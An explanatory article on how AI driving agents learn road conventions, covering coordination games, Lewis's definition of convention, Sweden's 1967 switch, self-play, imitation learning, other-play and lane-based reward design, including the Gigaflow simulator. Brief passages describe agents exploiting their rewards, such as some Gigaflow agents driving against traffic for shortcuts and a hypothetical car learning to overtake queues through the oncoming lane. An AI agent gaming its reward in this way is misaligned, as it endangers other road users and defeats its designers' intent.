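# Driving conventions in AI agents: reward design and learning from human behaviour

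## What a convention is and how driving agents are trained

A driving convention is a rule of the road that works because other road users follow it too, though a different rule could have worked just as well. The standard example is which side of the road to drive on. Traffic keeps right in France and left in Japan, and neither country would gain by switching. A driving agent, meaning a computer program that controls a real or simulated vehicle, has to follow the conventions of the place where it drives. It can't work them out from general facts about cars and roads, so it has to get them either from an engineer who writes them into the training or from the behaviour of people who already drive there.

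### The two-driver game

Game theorists describe the choice of which side of the road to drive on as a coordination game, in which each party does best by matching the others' choice. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each keeps to their own left or their own right without consulting the other. If their choices match, the cars pass and each driver gets a payoff of 1. If they differ, the cars meet head-on and each driver gets 0. Driver A's payoff comes first in each cell.

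| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If both drivers keep left, a driver who alone moves to the right lowers their payoff from 1 to 0, so left-left is an equilibrium, and so is right-right for the same reason. In the other two cells, either driver would gain by changing sides. The game also has an equilibrium in which each driver chooses a side by tossing a fair coin. Against such a driver, left and right both give an average payoff of one half, so neither driver gains by changing strategy, but half of all meetings end in a crash.

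Lepore and Stone point out in *David Lewis on Convention* that such games are unusual because the drivers' interests and the physics of the road leave the choice open. Each driver can decide only by what they expect the other to do.

A whole population can settle on a side without anyone planning it. *Measuring Conventionality* (O'Connor, 2020) models this with replicator dynamics, equations in which strategies that do better than average spread, for instance because people copy successful neighbours. If *x* is the share of drivers who keep left, that share changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*)(2*x* − 1). The rate is positive when *x* is above one half and negative when it is below, so a population that starts with 51% of drivers on the left ends with everyone on the left, and one that starts with 49% ends with everyone on the right. The result is stable, because if a few drivers in an all-left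 country try the right, they do worse than average and the practice dies out.

### Lewis's definition

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), used games of this kind to say what a convention is, and *Convention for One* (2026), a short philosophical paper that uses the same two-driver game, describes that account as arguably still the received view. The definition concerns a regularity R in the behaviour of a population P in a recurrent situation S. For driving side in the United States, R is keeping right, P is the country's drivers, and S is any meeting of two vehicles on a two-way road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the definition in five clauses, here in paraphrase and with driving side as the test case:

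1. Everyone conforms to R. American drivers do keep right. The occasional wrong-way driver breaks the strict wording, and Lewis's final version allows for exceptions.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. Drivers take blind bends at speed, which would be reckless without this expectation.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Drivers everywhere rank a safe pass, on either side, far above a collision.
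4. If at most one person fails to conform, everyone wants that person to conform as well. A single car on the wrong side endangers every car it meets, so the others do care. This is a stronger condition than equilibrium, which concerns only whether the lone driver would gain by departing.
5. Some alternative R′ exists, incompatible with R, for which the same preference would hold if nearly everyone followed R′ instead. Keeping left is such an alternative. This clause makes conventions arbitrary by definition.

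Lewis adds that all of this must be common knowledge in the population, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The rule about which side of the road to drive on probably meets this condition, since any American driver would be astonished to meet another who did not know it.

Critics have attacked nearly every part of Lewis's definition. The common-knowledge condition fits computer programs worst, because it would be strange to say that a simple steering program has beliefs about other programs' beliefs. O'Connor's populations reach a convention by copying alone, without common knowledge. A less demanding definition, from the economist Young (1996) in *The Economics of Convention*, is easier to apply to them. Young defines a convention as an equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction that has more than one equilibrium. He also describes life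 without a driving convention, where drivers would have to get out at every encounter and negotiate who takes which side. Some philosophers, including Margaret Gilbert, object that Lewis leaves out the sense that people *ought* to conform, a feature more typical of social norms.

Lewis argues that keeping right is still a convention when police fine drivers who keep left, because the fine changes the payoffs without removing either equilibrium. Suppose expected fines reduce the payoff for keeping left by 0.2. Two drivers who both keep left get 0.8 each, but if only one moves to the right, that driver gets 0, so keeping left is still an equilibrium. Only a penalty as bad as the crash would remove it. Lewis says the same of other things that favour one side, such as the position of the steering wheel.

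His account of how a newcomer learns the rule from other people's behaviour matters more for machines. Someone who has driven around the United States and seen many people on the right and none on the left can infer that almost everyone there keeps right. That driver can also infer that an approaching stranger has had much the same experience, even if the two have never seen the same cars.

### Sweden changes sides

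Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although its land neighbours, Norway and Finland, drove on the right. More than 90% of Swedish drivers had cars with the steering wheel on the left, which gave them a poor view when they overtook on narrow roads. Even so, 83% of voters chose to stay on the left in a 1955 referendum. Parliament overruled them in 1963, and a state commission spent the following years on new signs, junctions, road markings and a public education campaign.

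Sweden switched to driving on the right on Sunday 3 September 1967. According to The Local's *The day Sweden switched to driving on the right* (2017), the authorities banned non-essential traffic from 1 a.m. to 6 a.m. At 4.45 a.m. (4.50 in other accounts), every vehicle still on the road stopped, crossed slowly to the other side and stopped again. At 5 a.m. the radio announced that Sweden now drove on the right.

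Many people had predicted a rise in serious accidents, but on the following Monday the country recorded 125 traffic accidents, none fatal, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. Road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1965 to 1,077 in 1967, according to Popular Science. These declines are weak evidence that driving on the right is safer, because Sweden lowered speed limits at the same time, drivers were unusually careful, and accident rates had returned to their earlier level by 1969. The figures fit the simpler view that either side works about equally well once everyone uses it.

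They also show how long a slightly worse convention can last. Suppose that, because of Sweden's cars and neighbouring countries, two drivers who both kept right would have received a payoff of 1.2 instead of 1. In O'Connor's model, driving on the right would then have spread only after about 45% of drivers had switched together. A driver who switched alone would have crashed, so no single driver could have started the change. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) states more generally that individuals cannot change an established convention on their own. Sweden managed to switch because one authority could tell every driver the same date and hour.

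Today 165 countries and territories drive on the right and 75 drive on the left, and those 75 have about a third of the world's population. In 1919 the split was even, at 104 each. Between then and 1986, 34 territories switched from left to right, many to match their neighbours or after a change of government. Switches from right to left are rarer. Okinawa, which had driven on the right under American administration, went back to driving on the left, like the rest of Japan, in July 1978.

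Keeping to one side of the road is much older than the laws about it. Wear on the kerbstones of Pompeii indicates that Roman cart drivers used the middle of the street when they could and kept right when traffic forced them into two lanes. Japanese travellers kept left for centuries before a 1924 statute required it. Why particular societies began on one side is unclear, and little evidence supports the popular stories about sword hands and horse whips.

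### The arbitrary part and the functional part of a rule

Most rules of the road are only partly arbitrary. They have a functional part, which solves a problem better than having no rule, and an arbitrary part, which could have been different without making the rule work less well. In the rule about which side to drive on, the functional part is that everyone keeps to the same side, and the arbitrary part is whether that side is left or right.

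Traffic lights also combine a useful function with an arbitrary choice. Vehicles on crossing roads cannot all use a junction at once, so drivers do better with a visible signal that gives each road its turn. The choice of colours is arbitrary, and W. V. Quine remarks in the foreword to Lewis's book that the red light could have meant "go". Either assignment of the two colours to "stop" and "go" would work, but a driver who has learned the wrong one will be wrong at every junction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some game theorists treat traffic lights as a correlated equilibrium, in which each driver's action depends on a shared outside signal and no driver gains by being the only one to ignore it.

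Following distance is almost entirely functional rather than conventional. Suppose two cars travel at speed *v* and can brake equally hard. If the front car brakes, the rear car travels *v* × *t* before its driver reacts, where *t* is the reaction time. Both cars then need the same distance to stop, so the gap must be at least *v* × *t*. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is 45 metres. A society that settled on 5 metres instead would be less safe. Keeping the gap also benefits a careful driver when everyone else tailgates, whereas keeping left does not benefit a driver in a country that keeps right. Only small details are arbitrary, such as whether driving instructors teach a gap of two seconds or a little more.

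O'Connor argues that such mixtures are the normal case and that arbitrariness comes in degrees. She measures it with Shannon entropy, the average amount of information, in bits, that an observer gains by learning which outcome a population reached. If left and right are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one option has 50 times the payoff of the other, it has about a 98% chance of emerging in her model, and the entropy falls to roughly 0.14 bits. A word such as "fork" has far more possible alternatives than a driving side does, so it is more arbitrary. O'Connor acknowledges that the measure depends on how the modeller describes the situation, so the numbers are better for comparing cases than as facts about any one rule. For a learning agent, the entropy indicates how much it would have to find out about a particular society that it could not work out from the problem itself.

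### How agents learn to drive

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. For example, a simulator might have a straight two-way road with two cars 200 metres apart, driving towards each other, one of which the agent controls. Several times a second, the agent receives the positions and speeds of both cars and chooses how to steer and accelerate. Its policy is the rule that turns these observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and its choices are close to random at first. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to good results more likely. If the oncoming car is programmed to always keep right, the agent passes it safely only by keeping right too, and after enough attempts it does so every time.

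"Good results" here means a high total from the reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number for each thing it does. Training pushes the agent towards the highest total. On the two-car road, the reward function might give 10 points for reaching the far end, −10 for a crash and −0.1 for every second. A safe trip of 20 seconds then totals 8, and a crash after 8 seconds totals −10.8. Without the time penalty, a parked car would score 0, which is better than crashing, so an agent that crashed often in early training could learn to stay where it was.

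Choosing such terms and their weights by hand is called reward design. An engineer could also add 0.05 points for every second the agent spends on the right-hand side of the road. This is reward shaping, which means giving extra reward for behaviour thought to help, rather than for the outcome itself. Here the extra term would also train the agent to follow the local convention.

In self-play, the other cars are copies of the learner. On the same road, with the shaping term removed, both cars start out swerving at random. If more of the early safe passes happen to be on the left, training makes both copies more likely to choose left, which makes left still more successful. Soon the two cars pass on the left every time and score 8 each. A second run from a different random start may end on the right, also with 8 points each, because the reward is the same for either side. Engineers can detect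 the difference with cross-play, which pairs agents trained in separate runs. A left-keeping agent from one run and a right-keeping agent from the other will collide, although each always passes its own copies safely.

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy human behaviour. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, engineers record human drivers and train a network to predict what a driver will do from what the driver can see. The agent then takes the predicted action. An agent trained on recordings of two cars meeting on a Swedish road today would keep right, while one trained on recordings from August 1967, the month before Sweden switched sides, would keep left. Behavioural cloning needs no reward function, and the agent picks up the drivers' following distances and bad habits along with their side of the road. It handles unfamiliar situations poorly. Good drivers rarely drift half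 off the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back, and a small steering error can carry the agent into positions where its predictions are even worse.

On this toy road, self-play finds the functional part of the rule but leaves the arbitrary part to chance. Imitation supplies both, but only if there are recordings of local drivers. Real driving has hundreds of rules and habits, most of them less clear-cut than the choice between left and right. Which parts of correct driving can an agent learn from a reward, and which can it learn only from people?

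## Why a reward for safe arrival leaves the side of the road open

Rewarding an agent for arriving safely can't teach it which side of the road to drive on, because both sides earn the same reward. Training leaves the choice to chance, and separate training runs in simulation have ended on opposite sides. The missing information is a single bit, which a few observations of local drivers can supply. Agents without observations can still avoid crashes, but only by driving in a way that is safe whichever side others use.

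### The symmetry argument

In the earlier example, two cars approach each other on a straight road. A car earns 10 points for reaching the far end, and loses 10 for a crash and 0.1 for every second. The argument has four steps.

1. Swapping left and right leaves the task unchanged. In a mirror, a car that drifts to its left drifts to its right instead, but the trip takes just as long and a crash is still a crash, so the points are the same. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, define a symmetry of this sort as a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the rewards and the workings of the environment as they were.
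2. Both conventions therefore earn the same. The mirror image of two cars keeping left is two cars keeping right. If the first pair scores 8 each, so does the second, and more training can't separate them, because training responds only to differences in score.
3. Training therefore settles on a side by chance, as the earlier self-play runs on this road did. If nothing in the starting weights or the algorithm favours a side, each is equally likely.
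4. An agent that has trained only with its own copies therefore matches its society half the time. The history that put French traffic on the right had no influence on the random numbers in the simulator. The chance of a match is one half in France and one half in Japan.

The agent scores 8 per trip in a society that drives on the side it learned, but in a society that drives on the other side it crashes after 8 seconds and scores −10.8. For any given society, half of the training runs produce an agent that learned the wrong side, and that agent crashes whenever it meets a local driver. The average score over many training runs is therefore (8 − 10.8) / 2 = −1.4, although every agent scored 8 in training.

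A larger penalty for crashing doesn't help:

| Crash penalty | Score if the side matches | Score if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | −10.8 | −1.4 |
| 100 | 8 | −100.8 | −46.4 |
| 1,000 | 8 | −1,000.8 | −496.4 |

The penalty makes a mismatch more expensive without making it less likely, because it treats crashes on both sides alike.

Robots that move among pedestrians show the same effect. *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) describes agents whose reward covered only reaching a goal quickly and avoiding collisions. Two identical agents passed each other on the right, while two agents of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. The paper reports that such habits depended largely on the starting network and the randomly generated training cases. The researchers then added a small penalty for having the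 other agent on the undesired side. They could train the same starting network to follow right-hand or left-hand rules, depending on where they placed the penalty.

### Ten agents on a grid

The most direct test of this argument in traffic is in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019), which simulates a small town where ten agents move around a grid. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions or stand still. It knows where its goal is relative to itself and sees only nearby agents. An agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal, after which it gets a new one. It loses 5 points for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. The reward has no term for which side of the road an agent uses.

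The researchers trained 20 separate groups for 800,000 episodes each. They had to raise the collision penalty gradually over the first 400,000, because otherwise the agents could get stuck never moving. Then they placed one agent from one group among nine from another. Some combinations worked as well as the original groups and others did much worse, because some groups had learned to drive on the left and others on the right. A plot of the average movement at each point of the grid showed this difference.

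Lerer and Peysakhovich then looked for a way to train an agent for a group that already has a convention. They assumed that the engineer has a small set of observations *D* from that group. Each observation is a pair (*s*, *a*), meaning that an agent in situation *s* took action *a*. Their method, observationally augmented self-play, trains every simulated agent *i* to maximise a sum of two terms:

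expected reward of policy π_i among the other agents + λ × Σ log π_i(*a* | *s*), summed over the observations of agent *i*

The first term is ordinary self-play. The second is behavioural cloning, and it grows as the policy gives a higher probability to the observed actions. An observed action contributes log 0.5 = −0.69 if the policy gives it a probability of 0.5, and −0.01 if the probability is 0.99. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments. Since left and right earn equal rewards, even a modest contribution from the second term can determine which side the agents drive on.

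An agent trained by self-play and on 20 observed actions, two from each of the ten agents, could join nine agents it had never trained with and earn almost as much as if it had trained with them from the start. Behavioural cloning on the same 20 actions, without self-play, did not produce a competent driver.

#### When observations are sure to help

The paper also proves a theorem about a simpler learning process, in which two players take turns switching to the best response to the other's current policy. The basin of attraction of a convention is the set of starting policies from which this process ends at that convention. In O'Connor's model of a population, for example, the basin of keeping left contains every starting point with more than half the drivers on the left. The theorem covers players who start from a random policy but replace its action with the observed one wherever they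 have an observation. These replacements never remove a starting policy from the basin of the observed convention, and in at least one situation an observation adds new ones. Observations therefore never reduce the chance of learning the local convention, and one in the right situation increases it.

The proof assumes that the process always settles down and that the game has a property called Markov strategic complements. With this property, when one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the other player's best response moves closer too, or at least no further away. Choosing a side of the road fits this well, because the reward for keeping right rises as more oncoming drivers keep right.

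The theorem doesn't cover the neural networks in the experiments, where the observations influenced all of training and not only its start. The authors warn that this can create equilibria that the real game lacks. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. The only stable outcomes are all-A and all-B. But if the observations force one agent to always choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of them gains by switching to A. In theory, lowering λ towards zero during training removes this danger. The authors kept λ fixed, and their agents still learned conventions that fitted the groups they joined.

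#### Language and the stag hunt

Two further experiments tested conventions that are harder to match by chance. In the language game, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to move to that landmark. Both get a higher reward the closer the listener is to the goal. Any three different symbols can name the landmarks, so pairs trained separately could not understand each other. With fairly few observations, augmented self-play produced speakers and listeners who could work with an existing partner. Cloning was also enough for speakers, who only have to match three landmarks with three symbols, but it failed badly for listeners, who have to steer as well.

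In the stag hunt, some conventions are better than others. Two agents share an 8-by-8 grid with two plants and a stag. A plant gives 1 point to the agent that steps on it. The stag gives 5 points to each agent if both step on it together, and nothing to an agent that arrives alone. Ordinary self-play ended with both agents gathering plants in every run, because early in training a partner rarely turns up at the stag. To train partners that hunted, the researchers had to change the payoffs, giving 0 for plants and 0.1 for reaching the stag alone. Agents that trained under the original payoffs with a moderate number of observations of these hunters often learned to hunt. They then scored more than pairs that had trained together without the observations.

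This result extends the argument to conventions that are not perfectly symmetric. When one convention is easier to find, self-play is more likely to arrive at it, whether or not the local society uses it.

### How many bits are missing

Picking out one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits, so the side of the road is worth 1 bit, as in O'Connor's measure of arbitrariness. In the language game, each of three landmarks has a different symbol from a set of 20, which gives 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes, or about 12.7 bits. An agent that trains alone has a 1 in 2 chance of matching its society's side of the road, but only a 1 in 6,840 chance of matching a partner's whole code.

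Three observations can supply the 12.7 bits if each shows a different landmark. The first supplies log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits and the other two about 4.2 each. If the landmarks come up at random, an observer needs 5.5 observations on average to see all three. On the road, one observation of ordinary traffic is enough in principle. The traffic experiment used 20 actions, more than this minimum, but some observations, such as those of an agent standing still, reveal little about which side it drives on.

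Knowing how many countries drive on each side only slightly reduces the one bit of uncertainty about which side to use. People drive on the right in 165 of 240 countries and territories, so an engineer who always picks right will be correct for 69% of them, and 0.9 bits of uncertainty remain. Even this small reduction comes from facts about human societies, which a reward for safe arrival doesn't contain.

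The count also explains why cloning fails on data that are sufficient for augmented self-play. An agent that already knows how to follow both conventions needs only one bit to choose between them. A clone also has to learn everything else from the same 20 actions, including how to reach a goal and when to wait. The self-play agent learns those skills in its 800,000 practice episodes and needs the data only to choose a convention.

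Observations are easier to collect if the observer doesn't have to record the situation behind each action. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) gives the example of a French driver in England, who notices that traffic stays on the left without knowing what each English driver saw or intended. The paper calls such observations unpaired data, as opposed to paired data, which link a situation to an action. Its method, adversarial self-play, adds a third term to the training objective. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the agent's actions from the recorded ones, and the agent gets a bonus for actions that the discriminator misclassifies as recorded.

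Unpaired data rule out policies with the wrong mix of actions. With four situations and two actions, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. If all situations are equally common and the records show each action half the time, 6 policies remain. If the records show only one action, a single policy remains. Unpaired data therefore settle the side of the road if they record road positions, since in England nearly all of these are "left". Compass directions would not settle it in a town where equal numbers of cars head north, south, east and west, because left-hand and right-hand traffic would produce the same mix.

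Tucker and colleagues ran into this limit in their experiments, none of which involved driving. In one, a speaker sent messages to guide a partner to a fixed target, and the new agents had 4,096 unpaired messages from an existing speaker. With at most one paired example, they couldn't tell which message belonged to which situation. With two to four, adversarial self-play clearly beat both cloning and Lerer and Peysakhovich's method. In another experiment, a network that compressed images of handwritten digits reproduced the clusters of an existing network's code but attached them to the wrong digits until it had some paired examples. In every experiment, adversarial self-play matched the older methods at some point with half as many paired examples.

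### Coordinating without any observations

Sometimes an agent has no observations of its future partners. Researchers call working with such strangers zero-shot coordination. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a lever game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score 1 point if they choose the same one. With nothing to tell the levers apart, they match one time in ten. In a second version, one lever is worth only 0.9 points. If both players aim for 1 point, they have to guess among nine identical levers and score an average of 1/9, or about 0.11. The 0.9-point lever is the only one that both can single out, so they score 0.9 every time if both choose it. Agents trained by self-play never learn to choose it, because copies that train together can agree on one of the 1-point levers.

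Hu and colleagues propose a training method, other-play, that does find it. Where self-play maximises the score *J*(π¹, π²) of two agents that train together, other-play maximises

E[ *J*(π¹, φ(π²)) ], with φ drawn at random from the symmetries of the task.

Here φ(π²) is the partner's policy after a relabelling, such as a swap of left and right. In practice, the agents train on differently relabelled copies of the same environment, so they can't learn to rely on a choice that relabelling would reverse.

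The two-car road has two such relabellings, one that leaves everything as it is and one that swaps left with right. Under other-play, a pair that keeps left crashes in half of its trips and averages −1.4, as does a pair that keeps right. Suppose the cars can also slow to a crawl, watch which way the other moves and get past each other in a 60-second trip that scores 4. Other-play would teach them to crawl, because that scores higher than keeping to one side. The result resembles Young's description of life without a driving convention.

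"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" reports tests of other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints to reach a maximum score of 25. Since the five colours are interchangeable, agents can invent secret codes based on them. Agents from one standard method scored 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other runs. Other-play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.32, and adding an extra training task raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15.

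Other-play needs a list of the symmetries in advance. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) shows that entropy regularisation, a common training device that rewards an agent for keeping its choices random, can sometimes make this list unnecessary. The paper proves that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus for randomness leads every run to the same policy, which favours neither side of any symmetry. Under a strong bonus, then, training picks no convention, rather than picking one by chance. But in the cooperative game Yokai, a bonus large enough to make all runs agree produced very poor play.

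#### The label-free coordination problem

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best method for designers who can agree on a training method but have no common labels, such as a shared name for "left". Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, formalised this setting as the label-free coordination problem. Each designer receives the same task with its labels shuffled, trains a team on it and contributes one agent. The goal is to find a training method that gives the contributed agents the highest average score when they work together. In one of the paper's motivating examples, robots that learn by self-play to swerve left or right would crash half the time when they met robots from another training run.

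Other-play isn't always the best answer. Suppose two agents choose between two levers twice, earn 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and see each other's first choice. They have to guess in the first round, so they match half the time. After a match, they can coordinate by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either plan gives an average total of 0.5, and other-play may settle on either. If an agent that repeats meets one that switches, they mismatch in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and their average total falls to −0.5.

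Treutlein and colleagues fix this with a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several policies, scores them with a formula that all designers share, and keeps the policy with the highest score. They prove that other-play with such a rule solves the label-free problem, but they consider the solution unsatisfactory because the formula is itself an arbitrary choice that everyone has to share beforehand. It suits cases where a central authority can announce the formula to all designers, much as Sweden announced the date and hour of its switch.

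They suggest instead that designers should share only general ideas and write their own code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents trained with other-play coordinate when their code differs. They compared 11 versions of other-play in the game Yokai, varying details such as the type of network and the learning rate. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, against 4.89 for agents from separate runs of the same version. The result is encouraging, but it covers one game, and a single team wrote all the versions.

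These methods have a more basic drawback for an agent that has to join existing traffic. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that they are designed to avoid specialised conventions and that they fail with partners who use one. For example, a car that slows to a crawl whenever it meets another car is behaving sensibly if the other driver is also a newcomer, but it obstructs traffic on a road where everyone else passes on the right at full speed.

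### Does the real world break the symmetry?

One objection to the symmetry argument is that real roads aren't symmetrical. They have arrows, signs and one-way lanes, and most cars have the steering wheel on one side. An agent might be able to work out from these which side people drive on locally.

Some experiments seem to support this. *Nocturne* (2022), a driving simulator based on recorded road scenes, tested agents from five training runs in all possible pairings on 100 scenes, with half the agents in each scene from one run and half from another. The tests showed no sign of clashing conventions. *Nocturne* cautions that its agents still failed often in scenes with a lot of interaction, so clashes might appear once agents drive better. The agents' target positions and headings also came from recorded traffic, which already keeps to the local side of the road.

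Maps also encode the convention. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated cars start in a lane, face its direction of travel and have goals further along the lane network. Such a map records what local drivers do, so an agent that learns from it which side of the road to use is learning from its society, through the people who drew the map.

A cue that only distinguishes left from right doesn't settle which side the cars drive on. Suppose a sign with an arrow pointing right stands beside the two-car road. In self-play, the cars can learn to drive on the side the arrow points to or on the opposite side, and they score 8 either way. The reward leaves the arrow's meaning just as open as the side of the road. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tested agents that had no reward for yielding at stop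 lines. In line with this, hiding the lines from the agents changed who gave way in only one of 63 test situations.

The position of the steering wheel, by contrast, can make one side slightly better, but Sweden before 1967 shows why this doesn't solve the problem. If keeping right would have been slightly better there, as assumed earlier, O'Connor's model settles on the right whenever more than about 45% of drivers start there. Training that starts from a random share therefore ends on the right in about 55% of runs. An agent trained this way for Swedish roads in 1960 would have matched the real traffic, which kept left, only about 45% of the time, less often than if it had picked a side at random.

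Words might also break the symmetry for agents built on large language models, which read a description of their situation. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can signal with a light without losing any points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal. A pair with a shared code for the light earns 10 points, while a pair without one can guarantee itself 5 by removing the wall.

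Many of the models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat while GPT-5.2 read it as dog, and both justified their choice as the usual or natural one. Alphabetical order isn't a safe guide either, because *cat* comes before *dog* in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. More capable models weren't reliably better. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2. The models chose the safe option consistently once their instructions included a short principle against relying on arbitrary conventions.

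### Can the agent adapt after it arrives?

Another objection is that an agent could watch the first few cars and copy them. This is consistent with the symmetry argument, which covers only what an agent can learn from the reward before it sees any local traffic. An agent that copies the first cars is still learning from people, but later and from fewer observations.

Training has to give an agent a reason to check which side of the road others use. Ordinary self-play doesn't, because the agent meets only one convention. The simulated traffic would have to keep left in some episodes and right in others. It is harder to say whether simulated partners can teach an agent to adapt to people more generally.

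The agent also has to get through its first meeting safely. On the two-car road, guessing which side to use lowers the expected score of that meeting from 8 to −1.4. Slowing to a crawl lowers it only to 4, and after that the agent knows which side to use. Over 100 trips, slowing down for the first meeting reduces the total score from a possible 800 to 796.

Adaptation works well for the side of the road because a newcomer can learn the whole country's convention by watching any passing car. Other conventions come up less often and are harder to recognise. A newcomer who has seen one car keep right still doesn't know who goes first at an unmarked junction, and may not realise that there is a local rule to learn.

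## How engineers write driving conventions into rewards and maps

Engineers can supply the local driving convention during training, so that an agent doesn't have to discover it. They usually do this with a reward function that penalizes driving against a lane's legal direction and a map that gives that direction. The same penalty can be used in France and Japan because the map specifies which direction is legal in each lane. Large self-play systems work this way, including some whose developers say they use no human data. Choosing the size of the penalty is harder, because one large enough to keep cars out of the oncoming lane can also stop them from passing a parked van.

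### A reward that includes the side of the road

Suppose the two-car road is 200 metres long and the law says to keep right. A car drives at 10 metres per second, so a clear trip takes 20 seconds. To the earlier reward (10 points for arriving, −10 for a crash, −0.1 per second), an engineer now adds two terms, both charged per second:

- **Lane alignment:** −0.1 × (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the car's heading and the legal direction of the lane it is in. This is 0 for a car that faces the right way and −0.2 for one that faces the opposite way.
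- **Oncoming lane:** −0.3 × *f*, where *f* is the fraction of the car that is across the centre line.

A legal trip scores 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8. A trip on the wrong side of an empty road scores 10 − 2 − 0.2 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.

Both formulas depend on a map that gives each lane a direction, and neither contains the words "left" or "right". If the engineer reverses the arrows on the map and changes nothing else, the trip on the left scores 8 and the trip on the right scores −2.

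Self-play can still settle on the wrong side with the new terms. If both cars keep left, they score −2 each, but a car that moves to the right alone has a head-on crash after 8 seconds and scores −10.8. Keeping left is therefore still an equilibrium, as in Lewis's argument about fines, but it is harder to reach. In O'Connor's model, keeping right now spreads once about 28% of drivers do it, instead of 50%. If *c* is the total penalty per second on the wrong side (0.5 here), keeping left stops being an equilibrium only if 8 − 20*c* is below −10.8, which requires *c* to be above 0.94.

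### When the penalty forbids a necessary swerve

Suppose a parked van blocks the right-hand lane halfway along, and nothing is coming the other way. Passing the van takes 4 seconds in the oncoming lane and adds 2 seconds to the trip. The car could also wait behind the van until the simulation ends after 60 seconds. The table gives the scores for three values of *c*.

| Trip | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 5 |
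|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, legal side | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Clear road, wrong side | 8 | −2 | −92 |
| Swerve around the van | 7.8 | 5.8 | −12.2 |
| Wait behind the van | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Hit the van | −11 | −11 | −11 |

With a penalty of 0.5, the car drives on the legal side and passes the van. With a penalty of 5, waiting at the van scores highest, and even hitting the van scores better than going around it.

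A moderate weight doesn't always solve the problem. If the obstacle is 100 metres of roadworks instead of a van, and the car passes it at 5 metres per second, the trip takes 30 seconds, 20 of them in the oncoming lane, and scores 7 − 20*c*. Passing then scores better than waiting only if *c* is below 0.65, but removing the keep-left equilibrium requires *c* to be above 0.94, so no single weight does both.

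The engineer could suspend the penalty while the car's own lane is blocked, but somebody then has to define "blocked". If the definition covers a queue at a red light, the car will learn to use the oncoming lane to overtake the queue.

### Gigaflow

Engineers at Apple used a reward of this kind at very large scale in Gigaflow, a driving simulator that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe. Up to 150 simulated road users share each map and drive to randomly chosen goals. One neural network controls all of them, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. The reward has these terms:

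| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a waypoint or the final goal | 1 |
| Collision | Hitting another road user, with more lost at high speed | Random |
| Road edge | Leaving the road | Random |
| Comfort | Harsh acceleration or sudden changes in it | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane alignment | Facing against the lane's direction | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Lane centring | Staying near the middle of the lane | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
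| Speed | Moving forward along the lane | 0.0025 |
| Reversing | Driving backwards | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Stop line | Crossing the line at a red light | 0 to 1 |
| Time | Every moment in which the car is moving | 0.000025 |

Where the table gives a range, the simulator draws a new weight for every agent at the start of each episode, so the agents drive very differently. A car that faces directly against its lane for 20 seconds loses 0.5 points at the highest alignment weight and 0.005 at the lowest, plus an amount that grows with speed. Reaching a goal earns 1 point, so an agent with low weights can gain by taking a shortcut against the traffic, and a few agents do.

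Each agent observes its own weights but not those of others, so it must learn to cope with drivers whose habits it can't know in advance. Engineers can change the driving style without retraining by entering different weights. The researchers tried 200 random settings and found effects like those in the van example. A car with a high weight on lane centring stayed in its lane even when changing lanes would have brought more progress, and one with a low weight on alignment would make a U-turn to reach a goal behind it.

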